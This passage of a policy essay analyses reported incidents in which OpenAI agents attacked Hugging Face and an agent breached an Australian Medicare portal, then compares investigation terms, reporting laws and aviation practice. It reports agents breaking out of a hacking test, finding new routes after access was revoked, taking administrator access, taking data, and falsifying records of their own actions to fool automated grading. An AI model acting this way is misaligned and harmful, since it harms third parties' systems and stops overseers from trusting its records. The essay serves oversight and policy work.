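| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports |

OpenAI's staff noticed part of the problem at least three times before the attack. The alert on 27 June is the easiest to excuse, because a test of hacking ability will produce activity that looks like hacking. The discovery on 5 July was more serious, and OpenAI responded by revoking the agents' credentials and blocking the routes they had used. But the leaders responsible for detecting incidents didn't understand why the agents' messages to one another mattered, and within days the agents had found another way out.

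OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. It is now defining which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must take part and who can pause a test. Under such rules, the decision of 27 June might not have been left to whoever was on call. The rules would have helped less in May if the team that saw the agent's behaviour thought it was merely odd.

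Outsiders first learned of the attack from its victim, Hugging Face. The company had contacted the FBI before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible, and it published a full account on 29 July, four weeks before OpenAI did. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that this account included code and evidence from Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's report contained no code and left out the exact instructions OpenAI had given the agents.

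### The terms of the outside investigation

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research to study how the agents had behaved. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that they took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the records. This was less of a conflict of interest than a fee would have been, because they used the access for the investigation itself.

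OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, and OpenAI set the period to be studied as 26 June to 13 July. That period was reasonable for a study of the attack on Hugging Face, but it left out the first signs in May and the events after 13 July, when agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research systems. Platformer points out that OpenAI's report says little about that later stage, so the public has hardly any independent evidence about how far the agents got inside OpenAI.

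The agreement also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how much damage the attack had done and whether the planned remedies would be enough. OpenAI's business customers would probably want to know those things most.

The evidence improved a great deal during the investigation. The original plan was a single two-day visit. The investigators began with about 80 transcripts of agents' work that OpenAI had selected, and soon received about 200 more. OpenAI later estimated that these transcripts together covered only about 30% of the activity related to the attack. After the first visit, the investigators asked for broader data, but OpenAI said assembling it would take substantial extra time. It invited them back for two days in early August and two more in the middle of the month, when it gave them about 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple search.

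To test whether the new set was complete, the investigators picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and traced 99 of them to agents in the set. If the set had been missing the agents that wrote 5% of the messages, the chance of tracing at least 99 would have been less than 4%. This check is strong because it doesn't rely on OpenAI's word that it had handed over everything.

The extra data changed the findings. The investigators learned only on the third visit that some agents had successfully falsified parts of the records of their own actions. They found falsified records in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases they found were small tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler cases.

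Three other limits remained:

- **The main model.** An unreleased research model ran about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That was sensible containment, but it meant that the investigators couldn't rerun the model to see whether it would do the same again, or something worse.
- **Redaction.** OpenAI could remove any non-public information except an outline of the scope and terms. The investigators state that it removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they say so. It also limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, when their private report had contained more than 100.
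- **Reliance on AI.** The AI agents that did most of the analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and so may have made them look more innocent than they were.

Even so, the outsiders found a motive that OpenAI's report had missed or played down. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the answers, and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic marking worked so that they could fool it. Hiding the answers better would therefore do little to stop them.

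### Was it a good precedent?

The investigators think the exercise "sets an excellent precedent" and praise OpenAI's staff for answering questions and sharing data during a busy period. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, also credit OpenAI for inviting the investigators, but object that the company that built the model chose them and decided what they could see, although it had strong financial reasons to limit the damage. The company also decides what to do about the findings.

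The two sides disagree less than these quotations suggest. Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote after publication that the public shouldn't have to rely on companies to bring in outsiders or share data voluntarily. The investigation is a good precedent for how much a developer can show outsiders within a few weeks, but not for independence, because OpenAI could have ended it after the first visit. The investigators would then have had to publish a report with few firm conclusions, and nobody outside OpenAI would have known about the falsified records.

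Wijk and colleagues also admit that they worried about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of access would not have had this worry.

### The Medicare portal

Hugging Face at least knew that somebody had broken in. In another case that summer, the victim apparently had no idea.

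Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records or personal information. The agent ran on an internal-only model without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

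OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, while reviewing billions of past training and test runs. It told Services Australia, which runs the portal, on 10 September, 29 days later and 83 days after the breach.

The government then handled the message slowly. OpenAI had emailed it to an address where the public can report security flaws. Staff read it almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

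OpenAI had roughly followed the routine that outside researchers use when they find a flaw in someone else's software. But researchers who follow the rules stop once they have proven the flaw, and OpenAI's agent had already used this one to take data. Besides fixing the flaw, the agency needed to find out what the agent had taken and whether it had left anything on the server. That is harder after three months, when logs may no longer exist.

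OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's anonymous blog post *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The company now thinks it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It apologised for both the breach and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again to a parliamentary committee in October, as White reported in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

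### What the law requires developers to report

Ordinary data breach laws mostly put the duty to report on the organisation whose data was exposed. That doesn't work if the organisation doesn't know. New laws on frontier AI also put a duty on the developer, in addition to the duties to publish information described earlier:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | The EU's AI Act and code of practice |
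|---|---|---|---|
| What a developer must report | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury caused by stolen weights or loss of control; a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Much the same | Death; serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights; disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches |
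| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, with the same exception | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 days for a cybersecurity breach |
| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Do internal-only models count? | Yes, if they are large enough | Yes, if they are large enough | Usually not, because the Act covers models on the EU market |

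New York's duty has not yet taken effect. The EU's code also calls for updates while an incident is unresolved and a final report afterwards. OpenAI's reason for waiting in the Medicare case would therefore be weak under the code, because a company can send what it knows and add the rest later.

If each rule had applied to both cases, the first reports would have been due on these dates:

| | Hugging Face (OpenAI knew by 20 July) | Medicare (OpenAI knew by 12 August) |
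|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act | 23 July | 15 August |
| EU code | 25 July | 17 August |
| SB 53 | 4 August | 27 August |
| What OpenAI did | Told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July | Told Services Australia on 10 September |

OpenAI beat every deadline in the first case and would have missed every one in the second, though it is doubtful whether the rules applied.

Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack, so under SB 53 it would count as an incident only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agents did falsify some records, but where investigators could see the agents' reasons, the aim was to fool the automatic marking, not people. The law also exempts deception in a test designed to provoke it, but this test was designed to measure hacking. OpenAI could have argued reasonably either way, and it would have been the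 first to decide whether the attack counted. The same question would arise under the RAISE Act from January.

The attack looks like a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU's rules, but the research model behind most of it was never meant for release. The case for a report would therefore depend on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that ran only about 5% of the agents. If the research model had acted alone, OpenAI would probably have had no duty to report the attack to the AI Office.

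The Medicare breach involved an internal-only model, caused no known injury and included no reported deception of OpenAI. None of the three laws clearly required a report. The breach has strengthened the Australian government's case for introducing its own AI safety legislation in 2027, according to Information Age.

The triggers for reporting are therefore a bigger weakness than the deadlines. SB 53's triggers are especially narrow for security. A developer would not normally have to report the theft of a leading model's weights as an incident if nobody had yet been hurt, whereas the EU's code explicitly covers such theft.

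Another gap is that none of these rules requires the developer to tell the victim. A report to California's emergency office would have helped Services Australia only if the office had passed it on.

The rules also don't cover near misses well. On 5 July, OpenAI knew that agents had taken control of one of its internal services. If the reporting deadline had run from that day, a report would have been due on 8 July under a 72-hour rule and on 10 July under a five-day rule, just before the attack on Hugging Face. Under a 15-day rule, it would have been due on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. It's far from certain that an early report would have prevented anything, since OpenAI's own leaders had the same facts and missed their significance. But a regulator could at least have asked why the tests were resuming on 7 July.

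### How air accident investigators work

Under the international convention on civil aviation, the country where an aircraft accident happens must open an investigation, whether or not the airline wants one. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates. Airlines must notify the NTSB immediately of accidents and certain serious incidents, and must preserve the wreckage and recordings. The NTSB can inspect records and compel witnesses to testify.

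The manufacturer and the airline usually send experts to help, because they know the aircraft best. But the NTSB decides what to examine and writes the conclusions. The international standards call for a preliminary report within 30 days and, if possible, a final one within a year. The NTSB publishes its findings. It can't order changes, but the Department of Transportation has to respond formally to the recommendations it receives.

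The system also protects people who provide evidence, because its purpose is to prevent accidents rather than assign blame. American courts can't admit the NTSB's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, and strict rules limit the release of cockpit voice recordings. Pilots and engineers therefore have less to fear from telling the truth.

OpenAI had no such protection. Its outside lawyers hired the security company CrowdStrike and other experts. Companies often hire experts through lawyers because doing so can keep the experts' findings out of court. That is understandable for a company that might face lawsuits, but it gives the public less to learn from.

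The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack published their report 36 days after OpenAI's announcement, which is fast by aviation standards. Their investigation was weaker than an aviation investigation in nearly every other respect. They had no legal powers, and the company set the scope and could redact the report. They also depended on records that some of the agents had tried to falsify. An aircraft's flight recorder is a separate device that the crew can't rewrite. Developers could build something similar by storing agents' records where no agent can reach them.

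### What METR and OpenAI propose

After OpenAI's announcement in July, METR proposed that developers keep a systematic log of misbehaviour by agents and investigate the worst cases in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them thoroughly. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the two sets of questions that METR wants answered:

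1. What happened? This includes which models were involved, which safeguards were on, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether they deceived people, and whether they would have done worse in other circumstances.
2. Why did it happen? This includes whether particular training runs had rewarded such behaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedies would deal with the cause.

To answer these questions, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar cases. They might also have a model retrained without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner, as preliminary reports do in aviation.

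By this standard, the Hugging Face investigation covered most of the first set of questions and left out the second. It was like an air accident investigation that established the sequence of events in the cockpit but had no permission to examine the engine. A full answer may not be possible yet anyway, because nobody can reliably trace a model's behaviour to causes inside its weights.

METR's proposal would give investigators much better access than they had, but developers would have to agree to it. OpenAI has since called for Congress to adopt mandatory national requirements for AI safety, including clear rules on reporting incidents. Its October blueprint, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, draws on the Hugging Face attack and recommends that governments require developers, deployers, users and companies that host models to secure the systems they control. It also supports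 independent assessments and common rules on transparency.

OpenAI asked for such rules soon after its own failures, which counts in its favour, though it would also benefit from a single national standard if that replaced several stricter state laws. A duty to report produces only the company's version of events. A regulator that received only OpenAI's account of the July attack would have thought that the agents were trying to get the answers. Somebody needs the right to read the records to find out otherwise.

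A national AI investigation board could have that right, along with the NTSB's power to choose its own scope. It would have to be more selective than the NTSB, because developers and researchers were already reviewing tens of thousands of problematic episodes by September. Harm to an outsider would be a sensible threshold, and both the Hugging Face and Medicare cases would meet it.

### Would compulsory reporting discourage companies from looking?

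The Medicare case is also the best argument against compulsory reporting. OpenAI found the breach only because it chose to search old records after the Hugging Face attack. A company that never searched would have had nothing to report, and perhaps nobody would have known. Every deadline starts when the developer learns of the incident, so the law may reward developers for not looking.

Suppose a developer can spend $1 million searching for security problems and fix ones that would otherwise cost it $2.5 million. Searching saves it $1.5 million overall. But if it must report what it finds, and the reports cost it $2 million in legal fees and lost business, searching leaves it $500,000 worse off, so it may decide not to look.

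One solution is to make reporting cheaper. If confidential reports cost the developer only $500,000, it would gain $1 million by searching. Another is to penalize developers that fail to search. Suppose a developer that has not searched has a 40% chance of being exposed by a victim or an employee, and would then pay a $5 million penalty. Not searching would cost it $2 million on average, four times as much as searching and reporting. The penalty has to be for failing to search, because a penalty for the incident itself would apply equally to a developer that searched and reported what it found.

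The second solution works only if somebody else might expose the incident. Hugging Face detected its own attacker, but Services Australia didn't. A regulator would therefore also need to check that developers search their records, for example by asking how many past runs they have reviewed and what they looked for. Auditors could test this by planting a few harmless staged incidents in the records and checking whether the developer finds them.

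Aviation has both compulsory reporting for accidents and a confidential system for lesser problems, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes the names from reports, and pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

A similar division might suit AI. Developers would have to report any incident in which their agents got into somebody else's systems, whatever model was involved and whether or not anyone was hurt. They could report near misses, such as the discovery of 5 July, in confidence and without penalty. The protection would be weaker than it is for pilots, because there are so few frontier developers that an official could often guess which one had sent a report. It would still be better than the present arrangement, in which developers take a risk by reporting a near miss and can usually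 avoid that risk by keeping quiet.

Even when an incident report is confidential, the victim should be told about the incident. If a developer's agent had got into a hospital's records, for example, the hospital would need to hear within days from someone who could explain what the agent had taken. The hospital would also need to give developers a contact who could act at once, since an email to its public inbox might go unread over a weekend.
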